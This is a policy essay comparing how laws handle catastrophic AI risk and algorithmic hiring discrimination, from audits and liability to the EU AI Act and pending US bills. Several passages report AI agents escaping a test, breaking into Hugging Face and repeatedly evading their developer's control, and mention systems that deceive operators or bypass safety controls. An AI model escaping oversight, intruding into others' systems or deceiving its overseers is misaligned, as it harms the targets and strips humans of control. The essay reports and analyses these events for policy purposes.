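Testing before release suits the virus model because the dangerous knowledge is in the model itself, and because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Testing catches some bias too. A developer can submit pairs of identical résumés under men's and women's names and compare the scores. But this comparison misses the bias in a program that lowers scores for gaps in employment, which are more common among women. The two problems overlap when an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés, since one model might fail both kinds of test.

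In an audit, an outsider checks what a company has done. For the virus model, the auditor needs to know whether the developer ran competent tests, acted on the results and protected the model from theft. For the hiring program, the auditor mostly calculates selection rates from the employer's records. In 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that required employers to get such an audit every year and publish a summary. The two kinds of audit require very different skills, but the company being audited usually pays the auditor in both, so one rule on independence could cover them.

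Incident reporting is most useful for sudden events. If a user keeps asking a model how to make a virus spread more easily, the developer can tell officials, who can warn other companies the same day. Biased hiring software rarely produces a single event to report, because each rejection looks ordinary and a pattern appears only when somebody adds up months of them. The nearest equivalent is a regular report on selection rates and a notice telling applicants that software ranked them.

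Before using a system, a company can write an impact assessment describing whom the system might harm and what the company will do about it. This works well for hiring because the employer knows what the job requires and can compare the system with less harmful ways of choosing people, which a court might ask about later. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses, and a long assessment of the ordinary ones would contain little about the rare user who wants to start a pandemic.

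Officials could realistically license the most capable models, because only a few companies can train them. Licensing every employer that uses hiring software would take a very large staff, and a license could go out of date as soon as the employer changed the software's passing score. The license might also protect a biased employer, who could tell a jury that the government had approved the software.

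### Damages larger than the company

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one. That reason weakens once the damages would exceed the company's assets.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. At $7 million a life, the lowest official value that Shulman and Thornley use, the harm would be $7 trillion.

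- Expected harm to the public: $7 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $700 million a year
- Expected cost to the developer: $20 billion ÷ 10,000 = $2 million a year

A precaution that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth the money to the public, but a developer thinking only about damages wouldn't buy it. Tripling the damages wouldn't change that decision, because the company would already have lost everything. Its executives have other reasons to be careful, including the danger that the pandemic would kill them too, but they may also fear that a less careful rival will overtake them.

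Governments sometimes deal with this problem by requiring insurance, as most states do for drivers. An insurer could charge a reckless developer more and inspect its precautions. But Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If that is right, insurance could cover moderate disasters, but preventing the largest ones would depend mostly on rules that apply beforehand.

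Damages for hiring discrimination have a different weakness, which is that too few victims may sue. If the hiring program costs 1,000 women $50,000 each, the total is $50 million, which a large employer can pay. But if only one in a hundred sues, the employer pays $500,000 and may decide to keep the program. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that relying on lawsuits tends to underserve people who can't afford lawyers and groups whose members each lose too little to sue over. It also notes that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. Notices to applicants and lawsuits on behalf of a whole group would make punishment more certain, but neither would solve the problem of a pandemic whose damages exceed what a company can pay.

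### Expected lives and individual rights

Cost-benefit analysis can give very different answers about the same danger. Suppose there is some chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill one million people. The value of a rule depends on how far it lowers that chance:

- by 1 in 1,000: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 expected lives saved a year
- by 1 in 100,000: 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 expected lives saved a year

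At $7 million a life, the first reduction is worth $7 billion a year and the second $70 million. A testing program that cost $500 million a year would be well worth the money in the first case but not in the second. A regulator couldn't learn from experience which case is real, since even the larger reduction would prevent only one attack every thousand years on average. It would have to rely on indirect evidence and expert judgment, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred.

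Courts don't usually decide discrimination cases by such a calculation. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that Los Angeles broke Title VII by making women pay more than men into its water department's pension plan. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, but the statute protects individuals, and many women don't live longer than the average man. The city couldn't justify the higher contributions by showing that its generalization was true or that equal treatment would be expensive.

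Even when an employer raises the business-necessity defense in a disparate-impact case, the court doesn't subtract the rejected applicants' losses from the gains to the employer and its customers.

A single standard would therefore fail for one of the two problems. If an agency applied cost-benefit analysis to everything, an employer could justify discrimination whenever it was profitable enough. If the agency treated safety from an engineered virus as a right that no benefit could outweigh, it might have to ban every capable model, because no developer can show that the risk is zero. One agency could apply a different standard to each problem, but that would lose much of the simplicity people hope for from a single regime.

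### Three ways to divide the work

Law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in their Lawfare essay *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* for dealing with both problems together. They want "systemic" regulation, meaning oversight at every major stage of an AI system's life, from design and training to release and later changes. They think many of the same rules would help with both present and future harms, because either kind can arise at any of these stages.

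Their best example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A red team checking whether a chatbot produces abusive answers also learns how easily people can manipulate it and what dangerous information it contains. Government prescreening and liability for later harm could also serve both purposes. The political argument is that fear of catastrophe might bring money and votes to a law that also protects people from discrimination, and that legislators could later amend that law for more capable systems without starting again.

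The examples from Tokson and colleagues mostly use the same procedure to measure different things. A regulator who finds that a chatbot is easy to manipulate learns something about the risk from the virus, but very little about how many women a particular employer's program turns down. Tokson and colleagues also accept that particular uses of AI need their own rules, which is a substantial concession. Their argument works best for general-purpose models and for supporting rules, such as whistleblower protection.

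They also see little reason to think that addressing one kind of AI risk will interfere with addressing another. But the 2026 bargaining over preemption is one such reason, because a federal law on catastrophic risk could override state rules on hiring. A single law covering both kinds of harm would avoid that trade, though opponents could then weaken both protections with one repeal.

*Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a 2023 paper by Michael Frank for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends starting with catastrophe. Frank, then a fellow there, gives three reasons. Existential risk had the attention of both parties, and he thought their support would erode if Congress began with more divisive subjects. He argues that even a small risk of extinction deserves attention, as with the asteroids that NASA had been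 spending $150 million a year to find and track. He also thought that starting with the worst harms would reduce the chance that Congress would overregulate. In the meantime, he wanted federal agencies to apply their existing powers to AI.

The asteroid comparison supports spending money on unlikely disasters, but it makes AI regulation look easier than it is. Astronomers can find an asteroid and calculate its path, whereas Frank admits to "a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk". Congress would be starting with the problem it knows least about solving. Part of his political argument is also weaker now, since most of the members of Congress who demanded urgent action in September 2026 were Democrats and the president said he had no concerns about extinction. Testing for weapons, however, still has support in both parties.

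The more serious objection is that if Congress spent several years on other subjects after passing the first law, Frank's plan would in practice address only catastrophic risk. The plan leaves present harms to agencies that would use older statutes, and the EEOC has since moved away from enforcing the statutory rule on disparate impact.

A third approach is to match each problem with its own remedy. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank wary of broad technology regulation, reviews 28 concerns about AI. It concludes that only four need regulations written specifically for AI, and neither bioweapons nor discrimination is among them.

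To reduce the risk of bioweapons, ITIF would strengthen controls on laboratories. Those that let customers run experiments remotely could check who the customer is and what the experiment is for. ITIF would also have the Homeland Security and Energy departments develop tests for dangerous biological abilities in AI. For discrimination, it relies on existing civil-rights law and opposes mandatory audits of all high-risk systems because it considers the auditing industry immature. It prefers better data and standard documents in which developers describe how a model works.

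Unlike rules for American developers, checks on laboratories apply whichever model the customer used, including a foreign one or one downloaded years earlier. But they would not stop an AI agent from breaking into computers. ITIF also played down the help that chatbots give to would-be attackers, citing a 2024 report from a congressional commission, and models have improved greatly since then. On discrimination, it was reassured by regulators who had said that existing law already applied to AI. That view was reasonable in 2024, before the EEOC's retreat.

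Separate remedies can still be strict. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel doubts that one-size-fits-all rules can work for technologies as different as self-driving cars and military drones. But he thinks existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions" than near-term ones. *Mapping AI Policy* similarly warns lawmakers not to assume that a single omnibus bill will be enough.

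### The Federal Trade Commission's general power

The Federal Trade Commission already has a power broad enough to cover both hypothetical products. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

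The commission used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. From October 2012 to July 2020, according to the complaint described in WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, the company ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The commission's account, carried in WRNJ Radio's *Rite Aid banned from using AI facial recognition*, describes thousands of false matches. The system sometimes matched customers with people whom Rite Aid had put in its database over something that happened thousands of miles away. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. (The commission's term is "plurality", meaning the largest group.)

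Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) announced that the company would not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also agreed to a monitoring program if it later wanted to use similar systems for certain purposes, and it had to delete the data and the algorithms built from it. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* welcomed the deletion requirement.

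Like Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, these false accusations fell outside the main discrimination statutes. The commission didn't have to prove that Rite Aid intended to discriminate by race. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that the company was charged with failing to use reasonable procedures to prevent harm and with violating an earlier settlement. A developer whose agents escape from a test could likewise have failed to take reasonable precautions. This is probably the best evidence that one legal standard can cover both kinds of harm.

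In 2026 the commission turned to frontier developers. Its investigation became public on September 30, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. Its demands included documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered marketing materials, according to a source cited by Axios (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). The interest in marketing materials suggests the commission may be examining whether the companies promised more safety than they had. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic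 executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

Deception is a promising legal theory for catastrophic risk, because the commission can compare a company's commitments with its conduct without estimating the chance of a pandemic. But it also gives developers a reason to say little about safety, since one that promised nothing would be harder to charge than one that published a detailed plan and fell short of it.

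Unfairness has no such loophole, but its "likely to cause" standard is hard to apply to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the Federal Trade Commission argued that a small chance of a very large injury could be enough. An appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2018 for a different reason. The order told LabMD to adopt a reasonable security program but didn't specify what the company had to do. An order to a frontier developer could have the same defect, since nobody yet knows exactly which steps would keep a very capable model under control.

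Enforcement is also slow. The ban on Rite Aid came more than three years after the company had stopped using the system. It was still useful as a warning to other retailers, but a ban that came so late after an engineered pandemic would be pointless. The commission also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and private citizens can't sue under it.

A broad legal power lets an agency address either catastrophic risk or civil-rights harms but doesn't require it to address both, and the agency's priorities change with its members. The Federal Trade Commission punished Rite Aid partly over racial bias, but in July 2026 it proposed that federal law can override a state ban like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination.

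### California's suit against OpenAI

California has also tried using its own general laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which mentions AI. A public nuisance is a serious interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets, and a court can order whoever caused it to put it right.

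Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they were escaping. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which matters because courts are much more willing to blame a company for a danger it could have expected. OpenAI has also told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which makes it harder to present the July attack as a freak event.

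California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

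A suit like this partly avoids the problem of damages larger than the company can pay. The harm at Hugging Face was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and a court order could prevent a larger one. The suit also covers testing inside the company, before any customer has used the model. But it depends on a warning incident that does limited damage, and there might not be one before a model helps somebody make a virus.

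The unfair competition law could also apply to the hiring program. It lets the state sue over business practices that other laws forbid, so Bonta could use it against an employer whose software violated California's ban on job discrimination. One statute would then serve both purposes, but the definition of discrimination would come from employment law. Boone also reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over chatbots that allegedly harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged violence, so states are using the courts against several kinds of present harm.

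Private groups are trying to use the same law. In the week before Bonta's suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits drew up a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They ask for a court order rather than damages. California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property, which is much harder to show for someone who fears a future catastrophe than for a woman who lost a job. The nonprofits may still meet this requirement, because the state's supreme court has accepted that an organization can qualify by diverting staff time to fight the practice it is suing over.

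If either case succeeds, a judge will have to decide what counts as safe testing. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. In a hiring case, a court could usually learn from the employer's own records how many women the program had rejected. In these cases, the court may need an expert agency to tell it what to ask for.

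## What happened when governments put both under one policy

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered both dangerous frontier models and algorithmic discrimination. The European Union tried something similar with a statute, and Britain with a research institute. All three policies have since changed considerably, and their coverage of one kind of harm has lasted better than their coverage of the other.

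### Executive Order 14110

The catastrophic-risk rules in Biden's order applied to companies. A company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require this information. The order helped officials learn about a dangerous model but gave them no power to block its release.

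The civil-rights directions applied mostly to federal agencies. Biden instructed the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on hiring software, and HUD to explain how fair-housing law applies to tenant screening and online housing advertisements. The Justice Department had to study AI in criminal justice. Biden could only encourage the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency, to look for bias in lenders' models. The directions gave employers and landlords advice about their existing duties but imposed no new ones.

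Much of the thinking came from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding document that the White House science office published in October 2022. It proposed five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

In The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, the student activist Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called the order a step in the right direction because they wanted rules that addressed both immediate and long-term harm. They also warned that it would not be enough without an act of Congress. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

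By then HUD and the Labor Department had published their guidance. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports from the companies but had not finalized it. The revocation ended the reporting duty. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its AI guidance from its website within days, and HUD withdrew its two documents later in the year.

Both halves therefore ended at about the same time, but only the catastrophic-risk half was revived. The government's testing institute survived under a new name, and in June 2026 Trump asked companies for early access to their leading models, which in one respect goes further than Biden's demand for test results. California also used Biden's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 53. No federal policy replaced the civil-rights directions, and three months after the revocation Trump told agencies to abandon disparate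 impact altogether.

The case mainly shows that an executive order gives little protection after a change of president. Trump would presumably have revoked two separate orders just as quickly, so combining both subjects in one order does not explain the revocation.

### The budget office's two categories become one

Biden's order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, to issue rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB issued them in March 2024 as Memorandum M-24-10, which created two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if an agency relied on it for decisions that could seriously affect someone's civil rights or access to things like housing, jobs and benefits. It was "safety-impacting" if it could seriously affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, for example by controlling a dam. If an agency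 did not adopt the required safeguards for a system in either category by December 2024, it had to stop using that system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

Trump's budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memo has a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply, and they still have to stop using a high-impact system that lacks the safeguards.

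| Safeguard | Safety-impacting (2024) | Rights-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the assessment |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consulting the public | No | Yes, including affected communities | Yes, where appropriate |
| Checking for unequal effects on groups and reducing them | No | Yes | No separate duty |
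| Telling people about a decision against them | No | Yes | No separate duty |
| Human review or appeal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a human instead of the system | No | Where practicable | No |

The general safeguards remain almost intact, and the right to human review now extends to safety systems. Nearly all the lost protections concerned rights, and the largest loss was agencies' duty to look for unequal effects. Agencies must still consider civil rights in their assessments, but what that covers depends on what civil-rights law prohibits. An official who follows the president's order on disparate impact may look only for intentional discrimination.

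People accused by a system like Michigan's MiDAS would keep the protection they most needed, an appeal to a human, but they might not be told about it in time to use it. A job applicant rejected by a federal agency's hiring program because of a biased score would have lost more protection.

These memos are the best evidence that one set of procedures can protect both rights and physical safety. The procedures work for both because the agency using the system causes the harm and can test for it. They would not necessarily stop a frontier model from helping a terrorist. The memos did not apply to private developers or to national security systems, so "safety-impacting" never referred to catastrophic risk as Congress debated it in 2026.

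### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the largest attempt to address catastrophic AI risk and civil-rights harms in one statute. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment and using their faces or fingerprints to infer their race. Its other main rules fall into two groups.

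The first group covers high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions on public benefits. Developers must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Public bodies and some lenders must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. A person harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation. National authorities enforce most of these duties.

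The second group covers general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer has to test it, reduce the dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Congress could create a roughly similar arrangement in the US, with one statute and separate enforcers.

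The act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as public health and safety, so large-scale discrimination by a general-purpose model could qualify. The attention such discrimination gets depends on a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the act. Outside experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

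The first draft, from November 2024, put large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks, next to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. By the third draft in March 2025 the experts had moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. The final code requires developers to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
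- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A developer must also look for other systemic risks, and the code includes discrimination among the things to consider. But the developer decides whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk. If it decides not, the code's detailed steps for testing a risk and judging whether it is acceptable don't apply to discrimination.

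This ranking is defensible because whether a chatbot discriminates depends largely on who uses it and for what, and the act already had a set of rules for high-risk uses. Those rules were due to start in August 2026, only thirteen months after the experts finished the code.

Then the EU postponed them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start for uses such as hiring and credit to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It left the timetable for general-purpose models alone. As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

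- **In force:** the original bans, since February 2025.
- **In force:** the duties on general-purpose models, since August 2025, with the Commission able to impose fines since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027.
- **In force:** a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, since December 2, 2026.
- **Not yet in force:** nearly all the duties for high-risk uses, including the checks for bias.

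A rejected job applicant in Paris can still sue under older equality law, and the EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that even producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. But the AI Act does not yet require anyone to test the hiring program for bias, although since 2025 it has required developers whose chatbots might help make a virus to assess that danger.

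The amendment did add some protection against present harms, by banning nudification apps, which enable abuse similar to the deepfakes Harris described. The EU postponed the other duties because the technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were late and many national authorities weren't ready to enforce the rules. Still, the code left discrimination largely to the high-risk rules, and legislators then postponed those rules by sixteen months. Each decision makes sense by itself, but together they left a gap in protection against discrimination that neither group of officials had planned.

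### Britain's institute drops bias

When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government wanted it to study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes. The United States renamed its institute less than four months later.

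Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change. If so, bias was already a small part of that work, and the new name only confirmed a choice the staff had made earlier. The institute does research and can't order a company to change a model. Dropping bias from its remit therefore removed expertise and attention but no legal protection, since Britain's equality law didn't change.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights credits the government with important steps on some risks, "especially around national security", but calls the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but none coordinates the others. The committee heard about software for profiling prisoners that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and about systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable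 cause. It also found that developers can too easily pass liability to the organizations that use their systems.

Britain's experience suggests that other departments may not handle discrimination well, which weakens the argument that a government can safely separate the two concerns because those departments will cover it. The committee's evidence doesn't show that narrowing the institute's remit caused these gaps, many of which existed before the institute did, but the government didn't fill them when it made the change.

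### Cantwell's six principles

US Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework on October 7, 2026, that includes both concerns. In December 2025, she had criticized Trump's order against state AI laws for leaving consumers exposed to "AI-powered frauds, scams, and deepfakes", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). By March 2026, she was committed to a federal standard that would protect both consumers and national security, according to *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026).

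The catastrophic-risk half is fairly specific. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, would write standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would have to address cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape from tests. Systems able to improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would get extra scrutiny. A company could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

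The fifth of the six principles addresses civil rights through "Human Oversight of Consequential AI", alongside protections for children and support for workers. AI is consequential when it helps decide things like who gets a job or a loan. None of the six headings mentions discrimination, and human oversight differs from a ban on discrimination because the person overseeing a biased program may be biased too.

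The framework has no legislative text, so neither half can be enforced yet, but Cantwell's staff have thought further about the half on catastrophic risk. An aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said that tests for weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators. The aide left the penalties to later negotiations.

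The aide also said that the framework could become more than one bill. Splitting it may be sensible, since NIST has no particular expertise in employment law, but it would let Congress pass the part on catastrophes and leave the part on consequential decisions for later.

The U.S. Senate's *To provide a framework for artificial intelligence innovation and accountability* (2024), a bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, included a more detailed version of the second part. As introduced, it would have required companies to file reports on systems used in decisions about housing, jobs and credit. Cantwell, then the committee's chair, reported the bill to the full Senate in December 2024, and it expired a few weeks later. In 2026 Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care that covers only catastrophic risks.

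"Human oversight" can also mean two things. For a frontier model, it usually means that somebody can notice and stop an escaping agent, while for a loan application it means that somebody reviews the decision and can change it. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, builds on the British committee's point that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough. The reviewer has to be informed and independent, and Crick adds that they need the authority and time to act.

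Crick was writing about automated decisions, but the tests suit both civil-rights harms and catastrophic risks. The Detroit police who arrested Robert Williams were humans in the loop, but they trusted the software. OpenAI employed plenty of people who could have stopped its agents in July 2026, but they didn't notice the attack. A law could define meaningful oversight once and use that definition for both kinds of harm, though it would still need separate rules on what the overseer has to look for.

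Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has also tried to include both. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, which his office published in July 2026, combines "baseline safety expectations" with accountability for high-risk uses of AI, and adds rules to promote competition.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their plan on September 3, 2026, and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would create a cabinet department "to safeguard the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". That purpose is broad enough to cover biased mortgage software, but the bill's detailed provisions, as the sponsors describe them, are almost entirely about catastrophe.

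*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The act would ban developing or deploying either kind. Individuals who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

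The bill would also pause development of other advanced models (those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's). According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, and companies would then need a charter to build or sell such models. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as helping to design weapons, deceiving humans or modifying their own functions.

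The bill's ban could cause trouble because a system that matches humans across a broad range of tasks might already exist. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, so a court could have to decide whether the ban covered a product already in use. The pause could also cause trouble because its end depends on hiring. Congress could extend it for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the pause could rush to fill the posts with people who would approve everything.

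According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary lists no duty to prevent discrimination. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and a hiring program built on a small model could continue unchanged.

The sponsors have an obvious reason for this focus. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites AI systems that escaped control and broke into other companies' computers, and argues that companies have not kept their promises to stop when safeguards fall short. Sanders had different aims in March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would have stopped data center construction until Congress protected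 the public from AI's dangers.

Sanders and Casar could have made their department responsible for both catastrophic AI risk and civil-rights harms by borrowing Title I, on civil rights, from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), the House version of Senator Markey's bill.

Another of Markey's bills offers a simpler way to connect the two. The Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act, which Markey introduced with Representative Summer Lee, would require every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI to have a civil-rights office, FedScoop reports. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would clearly oversee AI, so it would need one too. But without a substantive rule, the department's civil-rights lawyers would have little to enforce against private companies.

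Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, points out that the Sanders and Casar bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. The bill's emphasis is still revealing because Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, whose members would normally be among the strongest supporters of civil-rights law.

### Whether one half is weakened first

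Discrimination rules lost more than catastrophic-risk or safety rules in the budget office's memos, in the EU and in Britain. Both kinds of rules in Biden's order ended when Trump revoked it, but only catastrophic risk has returned to the federal agenda. This looks like a pattern, but the few cases influenced one another, so there may be only two or three independent ones. The budget office's new memo followed from Trump's revocation, and Britain renamed its institute three days after Vice President Vance played down AI safety in Paris.

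Laws that address only one of the two concerns have also been weakened. Colorado's act on discrimination lost its central duty, and New York's act on catastrophic risk lost its ban on release. Separate laws look about as vulnerable as joint ones, which counts against the idea that combining the concerns weakens a law.

Elections explain the American cases well, since the new president disagreed with the old one about both AI regulation and disparate impact. They are a poor explanation for Britain, where Labour, the party more closely associated with equality law, had already been in power for seven months when Kyle dropped bias from the institute's remit. A wish to stay close to Washington or attract AI companies may have mattered more there.

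Industry lobbying is a plausible cause, but much of it opposes both kinds of rules. ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents app developers, urged voluntary standards instead of "fragmented, precautionary regulation", which could describe either a frontier audit or a bias audit. In July 2025, executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause its rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models for two years. They got most of what they wanted for high-risk uses but nothing comparable for general-purpose models, so lobbying cannot be the whole explanation.

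The number of companies affected probably matters. Rules on frontier models bind perhaps a dozen developers, some of which have asked for regulation. Rules on hiring and lending affect banks, employers, hospitals and their software suppliers, most of which have a local legislator who will listen to them. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members sell software to other businesses, wrote to Cantwell and Ted Cruz in July about policies that would speed up AI adoption. Requiring every customer to test a product before using it would slow adoption more than a rule for a few laboratories.

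Work on catastrophic risk also has support inside government that work on discrimination lacks. Whichever party is in power, defense and intelligence officials want to know whether a model can help build a weapon, and they can usually get money for the tests. Civil-rights enforcement depends more on who runs the agency. This would explain why these tests survived changes of government in Washington and London, even if talk of extinction distracted no one.

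The most innocent explanation for the EU's delay is that the standards were unfinished, and this explanation will soon be easier to check. The high-risk rules for hiring and credit are now due on December 2, 2027. If the standards are ready by then and legislators still postpone the rules, unfinished standards won't explain the new delay.
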